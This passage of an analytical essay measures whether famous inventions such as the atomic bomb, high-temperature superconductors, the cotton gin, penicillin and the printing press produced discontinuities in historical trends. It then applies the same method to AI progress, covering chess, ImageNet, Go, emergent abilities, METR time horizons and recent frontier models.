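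Korzekwa agreed that this was a fair point but said he was not proposing a law. Most technologies start out poor, and he thought there were visible reasons why the bomb did not. Little Boy used roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. Nobody wanted to use up such scarce material on a device that only demonstrated the principle, and the war demanded a usable weapon quickly and in secret. The engineers therefore solved many practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa contrasted this with the laser, whose physical advantage over other lights was at least as large as the bomb's over TNT. The first laser was still not very useful, because trying again cost little.

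The critic seems right about the size of the jump. But nobody could work out from the masses of nuclei whether the energy could be released, or when a bomb would be built. Most physicists did not think a bomb possible until shortly before the Manhattan Project began.

The complaint about metrics also applies in both directions, since it is as easy to construct a metric that jumps as one that doesn't. A fairer test would be whether people had reasons to care about a metric before the invention arrived. Explosive power per kilogram and per dollar both pass, so a smooth trend in one would not cancel a jump in the other.

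Korzekwa's reply also has a weakness, which is that it explains a single exception after the fact. It would be more convincing if other technologies developed in secret from scarce materials also had unusually good first versions.

### The supposed limit at 30 K

The critic advised studying the physics instead of the trend, but many people who studied the physics of superconductivity expected far too little progress.

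A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below its critical temperature. Physicists give these temperatures in kelvins (K), which are the same size as Celsius degrees but count up from absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K. In 1911, mercury became the first known superconductor, with a critical temperature of 4.2 K. The record reached 16 K in 1941 and about 23 K in 1973, then stopped rising.

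In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity with what is now called BCS theory. Vibrations of the atoms in a crystal, called phonons, make electrons attract each other and form pairs, which move without resistance. Many physicists inferred from the theory that no material could superconduct above about 30 K.

Mazin (2007), in *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity*, traces this limit to a 1972 argument by Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson. A stronger attraction between electrons raises the critical temperature. But Cohen and Anderson argued that a crystal would become unstable if the attraction exceeded the ordinary electrical repulsion. In Mazin's simplified version, the best possible result is:

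**highest critical temperature ≈ E × exp(−4 − 3/λ)**

Here E is the energy scale of the repulsion, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction. If E is 58,000 K (5 electronvolts), the limit is 25 K when λ is 0.8 and 53 K when λ is 1.

The argument never gave a precise maximum. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* attributes an estimate of about 10 K to Cohen and Anderson, and one of 30 to 40 K to McMillan, who reached it for different reasons. In *Design for a Room Temperature Superconductor*, Pickett (2006) recalls that claims of a maximum around 30 K were mostly unpublished.

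The argument was also wrong. David Kirzhnits and colleagues in Moscow had examined essentially the same reasoning two years before Cohen and Anderson. According to Mazin, Kirzhnits rigorously showed in 1976 that the condition for a stable crystal was less strict than Cohen and Anderson had assumed. That refutation came ten years before anyone broke the supposed limit.

The lack of progress probably did as much as the theory to keep people pessimistic. McKelvey recalls in *Understanding Superconductivity* that he once asked Bernd Matthias, who had discovered some of the best superconductors of the time, when to expect materials that superconduct at 77 K or even room temperature. Matthias thought they were unlikely to see one that did so at 40 K in their lifetimes.

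False alarms made real reports of high-temperature superconductivity harder to take seriously. In the 1970s Aleksandr Rusakov, a Soviet physicist, saw signs of superconductivity in copper chloride at up to 90 K, but nobody could reproduce the results reliably, and the signs became harder to find as the samples improved. Mazin now suspects that the bad samples contained traces of a real high-temperature superconductor. If so, the jump could have happened about a decade earlier.

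### From 35 K to 93 K

In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) describe how they broke the record at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. They specialized in oxides and had not joined the race for higher temperatures. The lack of progress since 1973 suggested to them that metal alloys were a dead end. A few oxides were known to superconduct, at up to 13 K, and they hoped to find better ones.

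Bednorz and Müller began in 1983 with nickel compounds and made no progress for two years. In late 1985, Bednorz read a French article about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that was being studied as a catalyst. He made some samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and a long vacation delayed the measurements until January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell sharply at 11 K. Within two weeks, they had raised the onset of the drop to 35 K. They were also lucky, because their method had accidentally produced a superconductor instead of the compound they had meant to make, which turned out not to be one.

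By the formula, 35 K was 26 years ahead of the trend. Another copper oxide, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, set the next record in 1987, at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* compares this increase with the average from 1911 to 1986, 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the extra 58 K would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the record was 140 years ahead of the trend.

An exponential through the same two points would reduce the jump to about 34 years, and the 1986 jump to about two years. The straight line is easier to defend here, because the record's growth had been slowing before 1986. Pickett notes that it had risen only 6 K in the 25 years before the end of the 1970s.

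Liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, was also cold enough to make YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconduct, while earlier superconductors needed much colder liquids. The American Physical Society (APS) describes an electric atmosphere at its 1987 meeting in New York, where bars near the hotel opened to physicists.

The formula probably dates the surprise a year too late. Grace considers the 1986 material surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, since it was not radically above the temperature trend. According to Zaanen (2010), in *A modern, but way too short history of the theory of superconductivity*, physicists immediately agreed that something new was at work. By early 1987, a forecaster who knew the field would have had good reason to abandon the old trend, but little reason to predict a gain of 58 K in a year.

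Grace wondered why the least surprising of these copper oxides came first. She guessed that there are many modest ones, and that a material becomes famous only if somebody discovers it before a more exciting one.

Late recognition contributed to the jump in high-temperature superconductivity, as it did with the bomb, but a huge budget did not. Until 1985 Bednorz was using another group's equipment, mostly in the late evening. New physics doesn't reliably produce jumps. Grace estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science of similar importance, and few of them immediately gave people a new capability.

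### The record today

At ordinary pressure, the record rose to 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years. In March 2026, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 K (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). They squeezed the material that had held the record since 1993, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly, which preserved some of the pressure's effect. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the material stays stable for only around three days at 77 K. When Deng and colleagues warmed one sample to room temperature, its critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 K.

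Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, observed superconductivity at room temperature in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen at 260 gigapascals, about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* compares this to the pressure at the centre of the Earth. The sample chamber was 10 to 15 thousandths of a millimetre across, and the team damaged at least 70 pairs of diamond anvils. They measured zero resistance and found that magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The team has not yet directly observed the material expelling a magnetic field, which is the other standard test.

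Neither the 298 K superconductivity record, set by a hydrogen compound, nor the latest record at ordinary pressure is a jump. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 K a year after 1986, but that series includes a hydrogen compound under high pressure. At that rate, the 298 K record came only about two years early, counting from the 250 K that another hydrogen compound reached in 2019. At ordinary pressure, the record has risen by 18 K since 1993, or about 0.55 K a year, which is not much faster than before 1986.

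The hydrogen compounds are also conventional superconductors, in which phonons pair the electrons as BCS theory describes. Many physicists had thought this mechanism could not work above about 30 K, but the current record, 298 K, is for a conventional superconductor.

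## Famous inventions that left no clear jump: the cotton gin, penicillin and the printing press

The atomic bomb is famous and produced a large jump, but many inventions remembered as revolutions look ordinary when measured in the same way. Grace had the impression that fame and jumps are only loosely connected. The cotton gin, penicillin and the printing press are the best-known examples of famous inventions without a clear jump, and Grace did not count any of them as a robust jump.

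### Whitney's gin and the two before it

A cotton gin separates cotton fibres from their seeds. The American inventor Eli Whitney built his in 1793. According to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*, the boom in cotton-growing that followed massively increased enslavement in the American South and contributed to the Civil War.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures progress by the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. The first credible figure for a gin of Whitney's type is for an improved version from two years after his original. That version was about 30 years of progress above the previous record, set by a gin from 1788. Only seven of those years had passed, so the jump was 23 years. Whitney's original was 25 years early if it was just as good, or 13 years early if it made only half of the gain.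 AI Impacts therefore puts Whitney's jump at 10 to 25 years.

Whitney's own figures would make the cotton gin's improvement much larger. He estimated that two people could clean 2,500 pounds a day with his gin, or 1,250 pounds each. Credible estimates for the slightly later and better gins are below 400 pounds per person. *The Disaster of Innovation*, a page for history teachers, puts the output at just over 50 pounds a day.

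Two much more obscure gins seem to have been far bigger jumps. The foot gin, recorded in 1747, had rollers driven by a pedal, which left both hands free to feed in the cotton. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. By the formula, each was more than a thousand years early. Before 1747, output per person had grown by about 0.05% a year, so a doubling equaled about 1,400 years of progress. Afterwards it grew by about 4% a year, so a doubling equaled 18 years.

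Whitney's jump is small because the researchers measured it against this faster trend. If the records of the foot gin and Eve's gin had been lost, Whitney's gin would have looked like a jump of more than a thousand years, which is roughly how popular history tells it. The jumps for those two earlier machines may themselves be overstated, because AI Impacts suspects that other gins came before them and left no record. Most of its sources are second-hand or third-hand, and it dated each figure by when it was reported, because it could seldom find out when the machine was built. Better data may not come soon, as very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a poster abstract for a 2026 historians' meeting.

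Output per person is also an imperfect measure of a gin's value to planters. Eve's gin was expensive and needed a reinforced building. Whitney's used wire teeth to pull the fibre through a grate, which was fast but damaged the fibre. Some planters kept using foot gins until the 1860s, so Whitney's gin probably wasn't radically cheaper for everyone.

Whitney's gin is usually considered important because it could clean short-staple cotton, which grew inland and stuck to its seeds, and earlier gins could not. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book was AI Impacts' main source, writes that most producers were already cleaning this cotton with foot gins. If she is wrong, the metric doesn't capture Whitney's main achievement, because it counts a pound of short-staple cotton the same as a pound of any other.

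American cotton output rose from two million pounds to more than sixty million within a decade, by 1805, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*. But AI Impacts found that output was already growing about as fast before Whitney's invention. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because production figures begin only in 1790. For earlier years, the researchers used rough export figures and had to ignore a strangely low one.

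Even if they are right, the gin may have mattered a great deal. Thirty times as much cotton needs thirty times as much ginning, and without a faster machine the growth might have stalled. An invention that arrives in time to keep a trend going will not appear as a jump in that trend, even if the trend depends heavily on it.

### Penicillin against a strong competitor

In June 1942 the United States had enough domestically made penicillin to treat ten patients. The drug was so scarce at first that doctors recovered it from patients' urine. By June 1945 American factories were making more than 646 billion units a year, enough for about 540,000 courses of the size that first cured syphilis in 1943.

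AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no jump equal to ten years' progress in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from the trend equalled five years' progress and came in about 1940, before penicillin could have been widely used. A national campaign of education, blood tests and clinics had begun in 1938 and may explain part of the fall, but the researchers found the timing strange and thought they might be misunderstanding something. The largest departure in the number of cases was four years, in 1944. That result is weaker evidence because the series begins in 1941, which leaves hardly any earlier trend for comparison.

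Penicillin had a strong competitor as a treatment for syphilis. Until 1910, doctors mainly used mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have helped. Doctors then began using Salvarsan, an arsenic compound. By the 1940s, the standard treatment was about a year of arsenic drugs and bismuth, and studies reported that it cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. However, Cleveland Clinic's *Syphilis 100 years later* describes arsenic as a treatment that probably did not cure the disease. For syphilis of the nervous system, doctors sometimes deliberately gave patients malaria, because it held back the syphilis and they thought it was easier to treat (Grace 2015, *Penicillin and syphilis*).

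Arsenic and bismuth were toxic and had to be injected for months, so perhaps only a quarter of patients stayed long enough to receive a curative dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. Its success rate in the United States was 85% at first and later fell to 60%. The old drugs cured about 23 of every hundred patients who started treatment, compared with 60 to 85 for penicillin. These figures come from different studies and may not define a cure in the same way, but the difference is large.

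On this measure, Grace thought penicillin might be worth at least thirty years of progress if treatment had improved little since Salvarsan, but nobody had the data to check. AI Impacts later guessed that penicillin did not produce a large jump even in the overall burden of treatment, including suffering, because the earlier change from mercury to Salvarsan had also been so impressive.

An easier treatment need not cause a sudden drop in deaths, for several reasons. Syphilis usually kills years or decades after infection, so curing this year's new patients prevents deaths spread over a long period. Estimates of mortality without treatment range from 8% to 58%, so many people who abandoned the old treatment would have survived anyway. For patients who would have lived either way, replacing a year of poisonous injections with a week of safer ones is a huge benefit, but it does not change the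 number of deaths.

The number of syphilis cases is an even worse guide to how well penicillin works, because it also depends on sexual behaviour and testing. Penicillin is still the standard treatment, yet the US recorded more than 200,000 cases in 2022, the most since 1950, according to ContagionLive's *Penicillin and Syphilis Treatment*.

Grace had chosen syphilis only because penicillin cures it. An infection that had no good drug before penicillin would have been a better place to look for a jump.

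### Counting books once a century

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives two dates for the printing press, 1492 and 1439. The first must be a mistake, because Johannes Gutenberg, its inventor, died in 1468. The second seems to refer to his earliest work with movable type. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) dates the first press to between 1446 and 1450, in Mainz, Germany. Europeans were already printing on paper with carved wooden blocks, and Gutenberg's main advance was a mould for casting metal letters quickly.

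The wrong date doesn't affect the calculation, because the data are far too coarse for it to matter. They come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, who estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. AI Impacts used the number produced in the previous hundred years, with one figure per century up to 1500 and one every fifty years after that. It found five jumps:

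| Year of the figure | Jump in years |
|---|---|
| 900 | 161 |
| 1200 | 134 |
| 1300 | 23 |
| 1500 | 180 |
| 1550 | 138 |

Three of these jumps came before the press, and the one in 900 is nearly as large as the one in 1500. When the data points are a century apart, a small increase in the growth rate can produce a jump of a century. Before the press, output doubled about every 104 years, or grew 0.7% a year. If it instead grew 1.4% a year for one century, it would quadruple, which would have taken 208 years at the earlier rate. The formula would count that as a jump of 108 years, although nobody alive at the time would have noticed an abrupt change.

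The last two jumps are also partly the same event counted twice, because both figures include the first fifty or so years of printing. The figure for 1500 also covers about fifty years before the press, and the figure for 1550 also covers the next fifty years of printing.

The change in growth rate is clearer, with output doubling every 43 years after the press instead of every 104. These estimates are rough, especially for manuscripts, and could be well off. But Our World in Data quotes Buringh and Van Zanden's estimate that Western Europe produced some three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. That is at least a hundred times the fourteenth century's yearly average, whereas at the old rate output would have grown only about fourfold over the two centuries. Growth certainly sped up, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the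 change took five years or fifty.

Book prices don't clearly show whether the printing press caused a jump either. Dittmar reports that books became two-thirds cheaper between 1450 and 1500. But English prices had apparently fallen about as sharply around 1350, perhaps because paper replaced parchment, although only 32 price quotes survive from before 1450. A forecaster who included the earlier fall might have seen the later one as part of the same trend. In the Netherlands, prices fell about fivefold by 1485, but that series has no data from before the press.

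AI Impacts would have preferred to measure productivity directly, for example in pages per worker per hour, but could not find such a measure. One price comparison gives some indication of the gain. In 1483 a press in Florence charged three florins per section to print 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato. A scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy, so the press was about 341 times cheaper per copy. One comparison cannot establish a trend, but a gain of that size would probably be a large jump against any plausible history of copying by hand. This may be why Sempere's *Added techprior database*, a collection of technological histories, does attribute a jump to Gutenberg.

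### Smooth trends through changes of technology

Poor records cannot explain every missing jump. Optical fibre replaced copper in telecommunications, carrying signals as light instead of electricity. Yet AI Impacts, treating past growth as exponential, found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the total bandwidth of cables under the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018. Bandwidth grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, during the dot-com boom, then hardly grew for 15 years.

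The reason seems to be that the first fibre systems were only slightly better than the best copper ones. The most advanced copper system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second but needed a repeater, which boosts the signal, about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second, but its repeaters could be up to 10 km apart. Multiplying speed by the distance between repeaters gives 274 for copper and 450 for fibre, a gain of about 1.6 times, or roughly five years of progress at the 11% a year that was normal then. Fibre's great advantage over copper came from decades of later improvement.

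AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) also finds no jump of ten years in the energy of the particles, in the energy available when they collide, or in the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a fast-moving particle. Physicists found a way to raise the collision energy without accelerating particles any further, by colliding two beams head-on instead of firing one at a stationary target. When a proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forwards. A proton with 30 GeV of energy (30 billion electronvolts) makes less than 8 GeV available for creating new particles, while two such protons meeting head-on make 60 GeV available. The change to colliding beams could have produced a jump, but AI Impacts' data does not show one.

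Physicists often convert collision energy into the beam energy that would be needed to get the same result from a stationary target:

**equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × energy of a proton at rest)**

Squaring makes progress look more dramatic, since a collision energy 10 times higher counts as 100 times higher on this scale. But it doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years, because squaring an exponential trend also doubles its growth rate.

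### Where to look for a jump

These two technologies are the best evidence in this group for real continuity, because people measured them often and in units that engineers and physicists cared about. For the gins and the books, the main problem is poor data. For penicillin, the yearly death figures are good, but they measure the drug's effect too indirectly to show how much of an improvement it was.

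Economists had found no effect of the printing press on overall productivity or income per person, but Dittmar found one when he compared cities. Those with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar checked this using distance from Mainz. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how the press worked, and cities nearer to it tended to get presses earlier. Those cities had not been growing faster before, and the effect of printing estimated this way was still large.

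This casts doubt on AI Impacts' assumption that an important novelty should also cause a jump in some older and broader metric. The press and penicillin were both important, but the broad metrics changed over decades, as people bought presses, learned to read or came in for treatment. The best place to look for a jump is the cost or output of the task the invention performs, and only if frequent records exist from before the invention. National totals can stay smooth long after such a jump. Dittmar notes that economists found no productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s, so smooth growth in economic output would be weak evidence that AI itself had not jumped.

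## Jumps and changes of pace in AI's own record

On tasks where AI performance has been measured for a reasonably long time, no program seems to have been ten years ahead of the trend. Programs for chess, image recognition and Go were sometimes several years ahead, and recent language models have usually been ahead by months at most. But performance on the newest measures is rising so fast that a jump equal to ten years of progress is barely conceivable, so the lack of one is not very reassuring.

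### Chess, photographs and Go

Two of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern AI. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the points in their games. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs from thousands of games they play against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of ten years in these ratings. The largest jump is four years, in 2008, and the ratings otherwise rose very regularly along a straight line.

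Even that jump came partly from a change in the testing. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a much stronger version of Rybka, the leading program, reached the top of the list. The average program gained about 120 points, probably because of the new hardware. Other rating lists still show a large rise on unchanged hardware, so some of the jump was real.

This record omits the most famous event in computer chess, the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue was a specially built machine, and the list covers only programs on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that machines had reached the bottom of the human range by 1957 and that, in the association's records, the best program did not pass the best human until 2006. The climb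 from weak human play to the top therefore took about fifty years, though somebody who followed only championship matches would have seen computers overtake people in a week. Deep Blue might still have been a jump in its own right, but the ratings can't show whether it was.

The other AI trend is the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs using a thousand categories. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4% and won by a wide margin, and researchers soon switched to similar networks. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that gain would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years early. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, and found no ten-year jump in either.

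This is weak evidence of continuity, because the trend is based on a single year's improvement. If the 2011 winner had improved by 0.8 points instead of 2.4, AlexNet's result would have been about 13 years early.

AI Impacts' 38 trends don't include Go, where a program probably came closer to a ten-year jump. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan (an amateur rank) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about eight years ahead of Bostrom's estimate.

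The ratings give a similar answer. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee about 1,800 points above Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, and equated one dan with roughly 230 points. At one dan a year, the gap equals almost eight years of progress, or a little less after subtracting the time that had passed. Some of the gap came from hardware, since DeepMind ran AlphaGo on far more processors than ordinary Go programs used. An earlier version on a single machine was only about 960 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about four years. The rate of one dan a year is also only a rough impression, so AlphaGo may have been anything from a small jump to a moderate discontinuity.

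### Sudden success on pass-or-fail tests

People have argued about whether language models gain some abilities all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, models below a certain size almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while larger ones often did. The graphs plotted ability against model size or the computing power used in training, not time. But developers often trained a new model with many times more computing power than the last, so a sharp bend in such a graph could appear as a sudden change between two releases.

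Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If the digits are independent:

**chance of a correct answer = (chance of getting each digit right)⁵**

A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a whole five-digit answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, while the score on whole answers seems to rise suddenly from near zero.

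Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the right one, and the sharp bend largely disappeared. In a large collection of language tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them similarly harshly.

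Wei replied that people often care about the exact answer, since a nearly correct sum can be useless. That is a good reason to keep the harsh score when measuring how useful a model is, but it has no bearing on how predictable the model's progress was.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps and that some abilities do seem to start abruptly. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text passes a threshold, even under smoother scores. Charlie Snell and colleagues then showed that developers can sometimes predict such a threshold. They gave smaller models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and extrapolated from there to models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

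Pass-or-fail results change even more abruptly when a task takes a long chain of steps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken all the way into this one, but the company's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in every run it completed.

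Suppose such an attack takes 50 steps and any mistake ends it. An attacker that fails one step in 10 will succeed about 0.5% of the time. One that fails one step in 100 will succeed about 60% of the time, and one that fails one step in 500 will succeed about 90% of the time. Real attackers can recover from mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. Recording how far each attack got would give much earlier warning than recording only complete successes.

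GPT-6 Astra also looks like a bigger jump on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles whose rules the model must work out without instructions. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 0.51% half a year earlier and an average of 48% for people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But on a test of computer use, it reports a rise from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for Astra.

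Broader measures show little or no leap. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on a different general index.

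These results don't contradict each other, because an average over many skills will hide a real leap in one of them. The leap in breaking into networks may be the one that matters to a bank. But it would be a mistake to calculate a jump in years from the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because the score started near zero. That makes the rise close to a first appearance, and AI Impacts left first appearances out.

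Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about big leaps and small increments need a scale on which each additional point means the same improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. AI has no such scale, and there may be no perfect one. Counting the months until another model matches a score would partly avoid the problem, much as Sempere counted years for the Great Eastern. But that requires waiting for another model to catch up, and the question is usually about the newest model.

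### From seven months per doubling to 3.6

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits a curve to the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

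In March 2025 METR estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That increase over 20 months implies a slightly slower doubling time of 4.2 months, but the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

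The doubling time has roughly halved, though much of the change is not new. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, gives three doubling times that depend on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The November figure is about 110 days, which falls between the last two figures. Progress had apparently sped up by 2024, but 3.6 months doesn't necessarily mean it has sped up again since.

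The trend in METR's time horizons is fairly clearly steep, but the exact rate depends on the tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By contrast, when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift those horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

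Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that two-minute tasks are almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts the horizon of the original GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and that of the leading models of early 2025 at about an hour, so some of the growth between them was probably easy, while growth since then has been over the harder range. If Fithian is right, progress in ability has sped up somewhat more than the horizons suggest.

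### A step up and a steeper slope

A faster trend can begin with a jump, as seems to have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies began releasing them in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, a combined score on mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the results of models from the following months.

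On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. For time horizons, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth. Reasoning models started a step above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not trained their models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change there.

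Several other curves that bend upwards fit the data nearly as well, so the data don't give a precise rate. They also don't show how general the change was, because the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them.

Under AI Impacts' rules, this is mainly a change of pace, because two years of further records confirm the faster trend.

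There are signs of another change of pace since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and saw results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

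The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. The public evidence for a further speed-up is decent, but clearly weaker than the evidence for the one that came with reasoning models.

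### Has any single model been far ahead?

We can apply AI Impacts' formula to individual models, using months instead of years. The table lists some leading models from 2025 and early 2026 and compares each with the one in the row above, assuming that horizons double every 131 days (4.3 months).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | starting point |
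| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | about 3 months early |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | on trend |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | about 1 month late |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 2.5 months early |

In the last row, for example, the horizon rose from 5.3 hours to 12, about 1.2 doublings. That would have taken five months at the assumed rate but took two and a half, so Opus 4.6 was two and a half months early. It would be five months early if horizons doubled every 196 days, and only about one month early if they doubled every 89 days.

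None of these departures is larger than the likely error in the measurements. METR (2026) notes that the mix of tasks alone can often make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or 4.3 months on the trend. The uncertainty is greater for Opus 4.6, for which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 if the low end is right, and 13 months ahead of the trend if the high end is.

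Cotra was surprised. The forecast in that article, made in January 2026, was a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. But much of the surprise came from uncertainty about how fast horizons were growing. Someone who expected them to keep doubling every three months, as they had since 2024, would have been only slightly wrong.

The evidence up to the summer of 2025 is against any big jump. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring the horizon to eight hours by then. Companies carried out several runs much larger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt saw only somewhat faster progress and no very large jumps (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

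The most plausible exception since then is Claude Mythos, a more powerful line of Anthropic models that appeared in the spring of 2026. Its time horizon does little to settle whether it is one, because when METR added an early version to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

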